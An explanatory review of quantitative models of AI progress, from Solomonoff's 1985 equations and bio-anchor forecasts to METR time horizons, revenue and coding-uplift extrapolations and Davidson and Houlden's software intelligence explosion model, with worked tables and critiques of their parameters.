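# Computational models of where advanced AI leads: how they work and what they can tell us

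## What a model of AI's long-run course has to specify

Computational models of AI's future use equations, simulated histories or chains of probabilities to estimate how fast AI will advance and what state it will leave the world in. Some are a single equation. Others combine dozens of equations about chips, researchers and national output, or treat developers and governments as competing players in a game. Most are recent, though Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of inductive inference, published one in 1985.

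"Endgame", a term from chess, is one of several names for the last stage of AI's long-run course. It has no standard definition in this field, and here it means the period from AI doing most AI research to a lasting outcome for humans and AI. Readers who look up the term will probably find Ziesche and Yampolskiy's *Considerations on the AI Endgame* (2025), which covers AI welfare, identity, ethics and the mathematics of intelligence. Its subtitle includes "Computational Frameworks", but its table of contents lists no simulation of AI's future.

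Even the start of this period is hard to date, because AI's share of the work depends on the measure used. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites two figures from the developer Anthropic. AI's share of approved code there passed 80% by May 2026, but the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision was 26% in August, up from 1% in March.

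### The parts of a model

Most of these models formalise an argument by the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and so could design even better ones. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". His argument describes a feedback loop but doesn't specify how much better each machine is than the last or how long each takes to build.

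Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, supplied rates, and his model is small enough to show every part that the later ones share. It begins with state variables, the quantities that a model tracks through time. Solomonoff had two: c, the size of the computer science community, counting machines as members, and x, the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1, and two rules move them:

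dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

Under the first rule, artificial computer scientists join the community at a rate equal to spending (R) times computing power per dollar. Under the second, computing power per dollar grows, in percentage terms, in proportion to the number of computer scientists working on it. The constant of proportionality, A, is a parameter, a number that the modeller fixes before the run. Solomonoff set it at 0.1733 so that a community of size 1 doubles computing power per dollar every four years, as the human community was doing at the time. R is an outside input, because nothing inside the model changes it. The two rules create a feedback loop, because more computer scientists make computing cheaper, which lets the same spending add computer scientists faster.

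The last part is an end condition. In these equations, c reaches infinity at a finite date. Solomonoff thought infinity was too high and used a community a hundred times the size of the human one as the end point instead.

Suppose the yearly budget would buy, at starting prices, a tenth of the human community's capacity. The model then reaches infinity after about 11 years. With ten times that budget it takes 4.6 years, and with a tenth of it, 21.5 years. A hundredfold difference in spending therefore moves the date by only about 17 years, because the feedback loop soon accounts for most of the growth.

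A model's results depend more than they seem to on which inputs the modeller sets from outside. Roodman (2020) makes this point about standard growth economics in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. If every input to production, including technology, responds to the rest of the system, steady growth essentially never occurs. Textbook models produce it because the modeller has included something that grows at a fixed rate. Similarly, if a model of AI assumes that chip supply rises by a set percentage each year, some of the steadiness in its output comes from that assumption.

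### The basic growth equation

Once c is large, its growth in Solomonoff's model depends almost entirely on the square of c, and his two rules shrink to one equation of a type that recurs throughout the field:

dS/dt = k·S^(1+e)

S is the level of AI, in the modeller's chosen unit, and the constant k sets the initial pace. In Solomonoff's case, e = 1. Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate, k·S^e, and how this rate changes as S rises depends on the sign of e. If e is zero, the rate is constant and S grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. If e is negative, the rate falls as S rises, so S keeps growing but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

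When e is above zero, each doubling is faster than the last by a factor of 2^e. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite time, much as the infinite sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … equals 2. If S starts at S₀, it reaches infinity at time 1/(e·k·S₀^e).

In the table, S₀ = 1 and k = 0.693 per year, so all three cases start at a growth rate that would double S in a year.

| | e = −0.5 | e = 0 | e = +0.5 |
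|---|---|---|---|
| S after 1 year | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| S after 2 years | 2.9 | 4.0 | 10.6 |
| S after 2.8 years | 3.9 | 7.0 | about 1,140 |
| S after 10 years | 19.9 | 1,024 | none: infinite at 2.9 years |
| Time for the first doubling | 14.3 months | 12 months | 10.1 months |
| Time for the fifth doubling | 57 months | 12 months | 2.5 months |

After one year, the three columns are close enough for ordinary measurement error to hide the difference. By year three, one of them has reached infinity. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, concluded that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth. In this equation, any positive e eventually leads to infinity, but at e = 0.05, with the same k, that takes 29 years.

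Hardly anyone takes the infinity literally. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve of this family to two thousand years of world population, and it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes this episode and notes that the population was still finite a month before that date. Solomonoff read such infinities as a sign that the equations stop holding before that point. Ord (2026) does too in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, where he lists possible causes, including the limits of silicon chips, of training data and of neural networks themselves. He still defends the curve, because it may fit well across a very wide range of capability before it fails, and a model need only work over a finite range to be useful.

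Ord's more damaging objection concerns the equation's form. If dS/dt equals S·log(S) instead of a power of S, S grows faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite, which the basic equation cannot represent. The equation also treats feedback as instantaneous, although training the next system takes time. If each round of feedback takes at least some minimum time, S cannot become infinite at a finite date, however much each round adds. Li and colleagues prove a similar result for a fixed delay in deployment. A positive e is therefore better evidence that growth will accelerate for some period than that S will become infinite on any particular date.

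### What S measures and what drives it

The value of e means little until S has a unit. Ord gives the example of chess, where computers' Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line. Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, and on that measure the same progress is exponential. General AI capability has no agreed scale.

Many modellers get round this by tracking effective compute, the computing power used for AI multiplied by how efficiently software uses it. If a developer gets four times as many chips, and better algorithms need only a third of the computation for the same result, its effective compute rises twelvefold. GATE, a model from the research group Epoch AI that links AI progress to the economy, relies on this measure. But the measure leaves out limits that more effective compute may not remove. Ord doubts that even an unlimited amount would make current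 kinds of AI good at work whose quality can't be scored automatically.

Software efficiency comes from research, and research meets diminishing returns. The usual way to write this down is an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

A is the stock of ideas, which here means software efficiency. L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If it is below 1, twice as many researchers produce less than twice as much. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. If β is above zero and the number of human researchers is fixed, A's percentage growth rate falls over time.

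Now let AI do the research. The workforce L becomes computing power times software efficiency, so A enters the equation a second time, and with computing power held constant the total exponent on A is 1 + λ − β. That is the basic growth equation with e = λ − β. Progress feeds on itself and accelerates if λ exceeds β or, in the more common notation, if the returns to software research, r = λ/β, exceed 1. Li and colleagues illustrate with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, values from Chan and colleagues' work, which give e = 0.39 and r of about 1.39. Jones took λ to be no greater than 1, so 1.40 is a generous figure. (Notation varies here: Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent, 1 + e.)

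Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes the same contest in words. The rate at which a system's intelligence rises is optimisation power (the skilled effort that goes into improving it) divided by recalcitrance (its resistance to being improved). If the system supplies the effort itself and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential; if recalcitrance falls, growth is faster still. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the whole hypothesis, counts Bostrom with Good and Solomonoff among its main defenders. Neither quantity in Bostrom's ratio has a unit, whereas somebody could at least try to measure the quantities in Jones's equation.

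Researchers also need computers to run experiments on. Modellers represent this with a production function, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs yields. In the Cobb-Douglas version, output is the product of the inputs, each raised to a fixed power. With two inputs and powers of one half, doubling one input alone raises output by 41%, however many times it has already been doubled. The more general constant elasticity of substitution (CES) version adds a parameter, the elasticity of substitution, for how easily one input can replace another. Cobb-Douglas is the special case where this parameter equals 1.

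The choice matters a lot once AI can multiply research labour but not chips. Suppose research weights labour and computing power equally, and labour grows a thousandfold while computing power stays fixed. With an elasticity of 2, research output rises 266-fold. With Cobb-Douglas, it rises 32-fold. With an elasticity of 0.5, it does not quite double, and no amount of extra labour can take it past double because computing power is now the limit. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that if the elasticity is below 1, software progress can explode without extra computing power only under conditions so favourable that a constant team of human researchers would cause an explosion too.

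The economist Robin Hanson used a CES formula for a different purpose, to describe past growth. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) fits two million years of estimated world output with three exponential modes: hunting, in which output doubled every 224,000 years; farming, every 909 years; and industry, every 6.3 years. The CES parameters set how abruptly each mode took over from the last. If a fourth mode brought a jump in speed like the earlier ones, output would double about every one to two weeks. In a later version, Hanson put the doubling time in days.

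That forecast rests on three past jumps, one of them from the growth of animal brains to the spread of human hunters. Its formula also implies that world output should have been doubling about every 13 years in the early twenty-first century, but Roodman notes that a doubling took from 2000 to 2019. Roodman's own fit to output since 10,000 BCE uses a smooth accelerating curve instead of separate modes. It gives an e of 0.55 and a median date of 2047 for output becoming infinite, and he admits that it doesn't match two centuries of steady growth per head in the leading economies well. Long economic history makes another acceleration more plausible, but it is poor evidence about when one would happen or how fast it would be.

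### Ranges in place of single dates

Nobody knows e, or most of the other parameters, precisely enough for a single run to be very informative. The standard remedy is Monte Carlo simulation. The modeller gives each uncertain parameter a probability distribution, then runs the model thousands of times, drawing a new value from each distribution for every run. The share of runs that end in a given outcome serves as that outcome's probability.

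If the basic equation has the same k as in the table, and e is equally likely to be anything from −0.5 to 0.5, half the runs never reach infinity. About 36% reach it within ten years, the quickest after 2.9. The other 14% reach it later, a few of them after many centuries. Among the runs that reach infinity, the average waiting time is infinite, because the wait grows without limit as e gets closer to zero. Li and colleagues prove the equivalent for their own model. This is a good reason to distrust any average date and to ask for medians and percentiles.

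Chance can also spread out a model's results, even when its parameters are fixed. Li and colleagues hold e at 0.39, start software improving at a rate equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months, and have improvements arrive at random moments. The smooth equation reaches infinity after 16.65 months. If each improvement adds 1%, nine in ten histories explode between 15.5 and 17.9 months. If each improvement doubles capability, that range widens to between 9.7 and 31.9 months.

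Big, rare improvements also make the explosion hard to detect in advance. An observer who knows the starting rate and exactly what acceleration would look like needs nine such doublings to distinguish acceleration from steady growth, with a 5% chance of error. Those doublings take 17.3 months on average, which leaves an average of 1.7 months before the explosion.

A wide spread of outputs can look more honest than it is, since the modeller chose the distributions that produced it. Running the model ten thousand times does not make a guessed distribution more accurate. The AI Futures Project says that data support only some of the parameter values in its *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation that runs from automated coding to superintelligence, and that the rest are "intuitive guesses".

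### Matching the framework to the question

The choice of question can change an answer more than any parameter. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. These dates are 69 years apart, although the two outcomes are easily taken for the same thing.

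A model-builder has to decide which question to answer before writing any equations, because different questions need different kinds of model. A growth equation doesn't represent who owns the machines. An event tree multiplies the probabilities of successive steps towards a catastrophe, but it doesn't by itself show when those steps would happen.

| Question | Kind of framework | What the modeller has to supply | What comes out |
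|---|---|---|---|
| When does AI reach a given level? | Trend extrapolation, estimates based on effective compute, surveys and prediction markets | A definition of the level, past trends, expert judgements | A range of dates |
| How fast does it go from there? | Feedback models of AI research, built on the basic growth equation | Returns to software research, elasticity of substitution, growth in computing power | The length and shape of the takeoff |
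| Who gains? | Integrated assessment models, which join AI to the economy; game theory for rival developers and states | Production functions, ownership, each actor's aims and options | Output, wages and profits; which strategies rivals adopt |
| How likely is disaster? | Event trees | A probability for each step, given the steps before it | An overall probability |
| What lasts? | Models with absorbing states (conditions that, once entered, are never left); written scenarios | The possible end states and the routes between them | The chance of ending in each state, or a worked-out story of how it comes about |

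## Estimating when AI reaches a threshold

To estimate when AI will reach a milestone, a forecaster needs a quantity that rises as AI improves, the level it has to reach and its growth rate. If growth is exponential, the time remaining is the number of doublings left multiplied by the time each one takes. Older forecasts are based on the computing power used in training and an estimate of how much human-level AI would need. Newer ones are based on something AI already does, such as the length of the tasks it completes, the money it earns or how much it speeds up programmers.

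### Setting a computing requirement

For decades, forecasters used the human brain to estimate how much computing power AI would need. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used the brain's operations per second to predict human-level AI in 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same method around 2000, and both predicted the late 2020s. The AI Futures Project calls the method's record surprisingly good, though that seems generous to Moravec, whose two dates are thirty years apart.

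In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra instead estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI as capable as a person. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* revisits the resulting report, the landmark AI forecast of its time. GPT-3, the most advanced model then, had taken about 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train. Nobody knew the figure for human-level AI, so Cotra chose several biological reference points, or anchors. The largest was the computation done by every animal brain in evolutionary history. Others started from the human brain and varied how far ahead the AI would have to plan, from seconds to years. Cotra took a weighted average of the anchors and projected when developers would have that much effective compute, with a median date of about 2050.

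The stranger anchors, which critics attacked, hardly affected the result. The requirement was about twelve orders of magnitude above GPT-3's compute. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, as Cotra assumed, closing that gap takes about 22 years, and a requirement ten times as large adds less than two more. (This calculation is cruder than Cotra's and doesn't reproduce the median.) At 10.7-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI found in later data, closing it takes under 12 years.

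Algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the gap between those two growth rates, on a logarithmic scale. Cotra expected algorithms to become roughly 1.3 times as efficient each year, but Epoch's figure is 3.0. Cotra came close on spending and chip prices but did not account for training runs getting longer.

The 1.3 came mainly from a study by Hernandez and Brown, which measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and found that the amount halved every 16 months, a 1.7-fold gain each year. Cotra lowered this figure, reasoning that progress is probably quicker on narrow benchmarks that researchers can aim at directly. But even 1.7 would have been much too low. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task with most of its gains already made, and later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks.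 Cotra had acknowledged that, of the model's four main components, this one had received the least time.

Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to the model kept a similar growth rate but let AI speed up AI research, which brought the median forward to the early 2040s. In 2025 John Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model and got 2030. The AI Futures Project reports that updated versions give dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s, and that GATE, Epoch's model of the same family, gives 2034 at its median settings.

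One bad input therefore caused most of the error. The blogger Nostalgebraist had complained early on that an elaborate model depended on one or two loosely guessed parameters, though he mostly blamed Moore's law and mentioned algorithms only briefly. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research objected that the model was overconfident because it treated key growth rates as fixed numbers instead of distributions. Cotra's report had given less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecasts. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expected a new paradigm to make the whole calculation irrelevant. No such paradigm has arrived, though he was right that 2050 was too late. The corrected date of 2030 still depends on the original, untested guess about how much computation is enough.

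### Extrapolating time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, starts from what models can already do. Its researchers give models tasks, mostly in software, that skilled people have also attempted, and measure each task's difficulty by how long people take to complete it. They then estimate each model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon is shorter because it requires a higher success rate.

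METR originally estimated that horizons doubled about every seven months. Using a revised set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196.5 days over the whole record but 130.8 days since 2023. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November, with public models reaching horizons of up to 27 hours.

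Extrapolating this trend has worked well over short periods. Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Early in the year, Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours, and Cotra responded with a post called *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. By November the original forecast looked about right, although METR had changed the tasks in the meantime.

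Estimating a date for automation requires choosing which horizon counts as automation. The table shows how many months it would take to reach each threshold from a horizon of 27 hours, counting 2,000 hours as a working year. In the last column, the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Horizon required | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months | Doublings that get 10% quicker |
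|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 9 | 18 | 9 |
| One working year | 22 | 43 | 17 |
| Three working years | 28 | 55 | 20 |
| Longer than any finite task | never | never | 36 |

The bottom row is included because the AI Futures Project takes it seriously. The project forecasts when an Automated Coder (AC) will arrive, meaning AI that can replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI company. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, cut the 80% horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the cut to how impressive Opus 4.6 was. Because he assumes the horizon doubles every four months, that one judgement brings the forecast date forward by about six months. By August the group was unsure whether any finite horizon corresponded to an AC.

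The group also argues that the trend should be faster than exponential. If AI will one day outperform people on tasks of every length, its horizon must become infinite at some point, whereas an exponential curve always stays finite. This is a reasonable argument about the trend's eventual shape, but it doesn't show when growth becomes faster than exponential, or whether it already has.

The doubling time has shortened. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put it at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. One explanation is a temporary boost from reinforcement learning, in which models train on tasks with automatic scoring. *METR Time Horizons* (early 2026) predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training took up a sizable share of computing budgets. The November figures show no slowdown yet.

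Another explanation is that the scale is uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated horizons for 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Any speed-up while models were crossing that range could partly reflect the scale. The leading models are now well past it, and nobody knows whether there is a similar range among tasks that take months.

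AI's contribution to AI research could also be speeding up progress. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026. They estimated that its models' scores on a composite of benchmarks were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). For models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

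### How far a time horizon carries over to real work

Errors in the human times have a fairly small effect on forecasts. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with realistic uncertainty about how long people take, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at 3.6 months per doubling, that shifts a forecast by only about four months. The doubling time would also be wrong if METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, which remains untested.

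The larger doubt is whether horizons measured on benchmark tasks carry over to work inside companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates derived from METR's benchmark with data that OpenAI and Google released about their internal work. For the same models at 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so it would delay any threshold by 18 months if both horizons grew at METR's current rate. Naam argues that the internal horizon is growing much more slowly, which would make the delay far longer.

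Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a much smaller gap. It estimates that horizons on randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies are only two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, and that the gap isn't growing rapidly. On software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, it estimates horizons about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks. Some of the disagreement may come from Naam's 80% standard. Critics said some of the internal tasks may have been impossible, and a handful of those would lower an 80% horizon more than a 50% one. By either estimate, a model has different horizons on different kinds of tasks, and they differ by more than a year's progress.

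METR's newer tests suggest that its checkable tasks leave out some abilities. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An AI could therefore reach a one-year horizon on checkable programming tasks and still be poor at deciding what to build.

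### Extrapolating revenue

Revenue avoids some of this artificiality, since customers pay for AI to do their own work. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project estimated that frontier AI companies' combined revenue was about $20 billion and growing 4.1-fold a year. If revenue kept growing at that rate, it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world's economic output, around the end of 2031. If it grew tenfold a year, as Anthropic's own revenue had for several years, it would get there in 2029.

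The AI Futures Project admits that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off. There is also no obvious revenue at which AI becomes able to replace programmers. The project's August 2026 version tries to account for levelling off by tying revenue to capability, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. So far, the leading developer's revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the index, which is rising by about 15 points a year. The project expects revenue growth to slow anyway and uses the current rate of five- to sevenfold a year.

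With the two linked, a slowdown in data-centre construction, for instance, can affect revenue. But the revenue at which an AC arrives is still a guess. Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company devotes to customers, and neither is a good indicator of whether its AI can do a programmer's job.

### The three-parameter uplift model

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, give most weight to a different measure. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so their simple model tracks uplift minus 1, the gain over unaided work, and assumes that this gain grows exponentially:

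u(t) = 1 + (u₀ − 1)·2^(t/d)

Here u₀ is the uplift today, t is time in months and d is the doubling time of the gain. If an AC corresponds to an uplift of U, the wait is

t = d·log₂[(U − 1)/(u₀ − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median values in August were a current uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 for an AC, and a doubling time of five months. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, has to rise from 1 to 19. That takes log₂ 19, or 4.25, doublings, which is about 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026, the AC arrives in May 2028.

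| Uplift now | Uplift needed | Doubling time (months) | Doublings | Wait (months) | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 5 | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 20 | 3.5 | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 32 | 5 | 4.95 | 25 | September 2028 |
| 2 | 32 | 3.5 | 4.95 | 17 | January 2028 |
| 4 | 20 | 5 | 2.66 | 13 | September 2027 |
| 1.2 | 20 | 5 | 6.57 | 33 | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | 20 | 5 | 8.89 | 44 | April 2030 |

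Raising the threshold from 20 to 32 delays the projected date by less than four months, and shortening the doubling time from 5 to 3.5 months brings it forward by just over six. The starting value matters much more. The dates in the last three rows span more than two and a half years, and each row uses a reported figure for AI's present effect.

The 1.04 and 1.2 are the ends of a range from a METR study of developers. METR thinks they are too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The 4 is the geometric mean of an internal Anthropic survey from April 2026, and Kokotajlo and his co-authors suspect that employees overestimate. Kokotajlo's 2 is a judgement between these. Measuring output doesn't resolve the disagreement either. Epoch AI used language models to estimate how long the work of 41 core contributors to OpenAI's Codex repository would have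 taken without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, the estimate exceeded 24 hours for 8% of contributor-days, up from 2% a year earlier. But Epoch treats such estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less, or something different.

The doubling time is less well supported. In two Anthropic surveys about seven months apart, reported uplift went from 1.25 to 4. The gain therefore rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which is about 3.6 doublings of two months each. The second survey covered Claude Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's long-term capability trend, and correcting for that gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo lengthened it to five, partly out of deference to colleagues. If employees overestimate the gain by a constant proportion, the doubling time doesn't change, but the two surveys also differed in method. The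 first figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean. I would not put much weight on a growth rate drawn from those two figures.

### Which uplift would mean full automation

AI can greatly speed up coding without replacing programmers. If AI does its share of the coding instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, an uplift of 20 means that people still do 5% of the original work, and an uplift of 32 means that they still do about 3%. A reader of the August post similarly objected that however much AI multiplies a human programmer's output, the multiple alone doesn't show that AI can produce anything without a human.

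The AI Futures Project's full model assumes that the share of coding tasks AI can do reaches 100% at a finite level of capability, because the group finds it unrealistic that people would keep an advantage at some tasks forever. In the median run, this happens at an uplift of 32. The group lowered that to 20 for the simple model because the full model ignores the possibility that AI completes tasks less efficiently than people do. If the last few per cent of the work turn out to be much harder than the rest, uplift could pass either number well before an AC exists.

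Kokotajlo is somewhat encouraged that the methods based on horizons, revenue and uplift all give similar dates. The methods are less independent than they look, because the same people chose the parameters for all three. They say they tried not to look at the results while choosing, with one exception, and accept that they may have favoured their existing views without noticing. Their overall forecasts in August also differed more than the agreement between methods suggests. Kokotajlo's median for an AC was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030, with a 90th percentile of 2070 for Lifland. These forecasts all assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

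### Later dates from expert surveys

The 2023 survey of AI researchers gave much later median dates, 2047 and 2116, for milestones much broader than an AC. A milestone that covers every task is reached only when AI can do the last of them, so a respondent could expect automated coding in 2028 and still answer 2047. This difference in breadth explains only part of the gap, because the AI Futures Project also forecasts AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a standard similar to the survey's for desk work. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written after METR's Anthropic assessment, reports that the project's forecasters put the chance of such AI before 2028 at 35 to 65%.

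The researchers answered about three years before that assessment came out, and some may since have changed their minds. The AI Futures Project also points out that their answers shifted a great deal depending on whether the question asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year by which the milestone would reach a given probability. Prediction markets were closer to the modellers. In December 2025, a combination of two of them gave even odds of human-level AI by 2030.

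## Modelling AI that speeds up AI research

Forecasting when an Automated Coder will arrive does not settle how fast AI will improve afterwards. Better AI supplies more research labour, but each further improvement takes more labour to find, and the pace depends on which effect is stronger. Eth and Davidson argued in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the extra labour could outweigh the rising difficulty. Later that year, Davidson and Houlden quantified the two effects in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), using a model simple enough to work through by hand.

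### The condition for acceleration

The simulation starts on the day when AI takes over all the research at an AI company. From then on the company's computing power stays constant, and nobody pauses the work for safety checks or legal review. Three equations describe what happens next:

dS/dt = a·R^λ·S^(1−β)

R = L^α·C^(1−α)

L = d·S

The first equation is Jones's, with software efficiency S as the stock of ideas and a combined research input R in place of the number of researchers. The second combines cognitive labour L and computing power for experiments C into R, using the Cobb-Douglas form with weight α on labour. The third feeds software efficiency back into research. AI now supplies all the labour, so doubling S doubles L. The constants a and d only set the starting pace.

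Put the third equation into the second and the result into the first, and S is the only thing left that changes. Its growth rate is

K·S^(λα − β)

where K collects the constants, including C. This is the basic growth equation again, with e = λα − β. In the version without experiments, e was λ − β. It is smaller here because extra labour now raises only one of two research inputs.

The doubling time is ln 2 divided by the growth rate. When S doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λα − β), so

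next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(β − λα)

Davidson and Houlden then replace α, λ and β with two quantities that are easier to estimate. One is p = λα, the number of times the pace of progress doubles when parallel labour doubles. The other is r = λα/β, the returns to software research. The exponent β − λα becomes p(1/r − 1), which is negative only if r is above 1. In that case each doubling is quicker than the last.

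To see the same condition without the algebra, suppose that doubling cumulative research effort makes software double r times. The AI workforce is then 2^r times as large. If r is above 1, the workforce has more than doubled, so the next doubling of cumulative effort takes less time than the last. If r is below 1, the next doubling takes longer.

A constant r above 1 would send S to infinity, so the model also sets a ceiling at the best software the company's chips could ever run. Each time S doubles, r falls by a fixed amount, reaching zero at the ceiling. Davidson and Houlden accept that returns might instead collapse long before the ceiling, or hold up until software is within a factor of ten of it.

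### Estimating the parameters

How much faster software improves on the first day depends on how much labour the AI supplies. Davidson and Houlden assume that 30 AI systems replace each researcher, each as capable as that person but thinking 30 times as fast. Labour therefore rises 900-fold. They convert several kinds of evidence into a speed-up of software progress:

- Five AI researchers, asked directly about this scenario, gave answers equivalent to about 10.
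- The same researchers gave answers equivalent to 28 when asked about each source of speed-up separately.
- Researchers interviewed for *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, thought that a tenth of the computing power would slow them by 40%, which implies about 21.
- The model's own equations give 15. Thirty times as many researchers raise the pace 2.8-fold, and thirty times the thinking speed raises it 5.5-fold.

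Davidson and Houlden settle on a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8, lower than any of these, because weaker AI will already have made some of the easy improvements by then.

They base their estimate of r on Epoch AI's image recognition data, in which training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. They then make five adjustments to this figure.

| Step | r afterwards |
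|---|---|
| Image-recognition data | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes AI more capable, which is worth more than extra copies | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and other work after the main training run adds further gains | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get bigger machines to invent new algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software improves between now and full automation | 1.2 |

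The last figure is close to the first only because large adjustments happen to cancel out. One of these, in the fifth row, relies on the same AlexNet measurement that made Cotra's 2020 forecast too slow. Without that adjustment, the median would be about 2.1. Davidson and Houlden draw r from a log-uniform distribution between a third of the median and three times the median (0.4 to 3.6), and r exceeds 1 in 58% of runs. With a median of 2.1 and the same relative spread, r would exceed 1 in 84% of runs.

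The estimated distance to the ceiling has the weakest support. A person's lifetime of learning takes perhaps 10²⁴ operations, and the first AI to automate research might take 10²⁸ to train, so matching human efficiency would be a gain of about four orders of magnitude. Allowing for uncertainty, Davidson and Houlden use two to six. They then list ways AI could learn more efficiently than humans. A brain has far more connections than a lifetime of experience can train properly, and avoiding that mismatch might give the largest gain, a factor of 10 to 100,000. Better teaching material might add a factor of 3 to 300, and AI systems that share their internal states instead of talking might add a factor of 3 to 10. All the listed gains together come to four to 14 orders of magnitude, but Davidson and Houlden lower the top to ten because 14 seemed extreme and some of the gains may overlap.

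The total is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this equals 6 to 16 years of progress at that pace. The largest gain Epoch AI has documented is two orders of magnitude over three years, for matching GPT-2.

### One year of the feedback loop

Davidson and Houlden estimate that software has recently doubled about every three months, where a doubling means any improvement as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI. An eightfold speed-up shortens the doubling time to 0.375 months. If r is 1 and there is no ceiling, the doubling time stays at 0.375 months and software doubles 32 times in a year, which would have taken eight years at the old pace. In their model, software accounts for only half of recent progress and growth in computing power for the rest, so eight years of software progress count as four years of progress overall.

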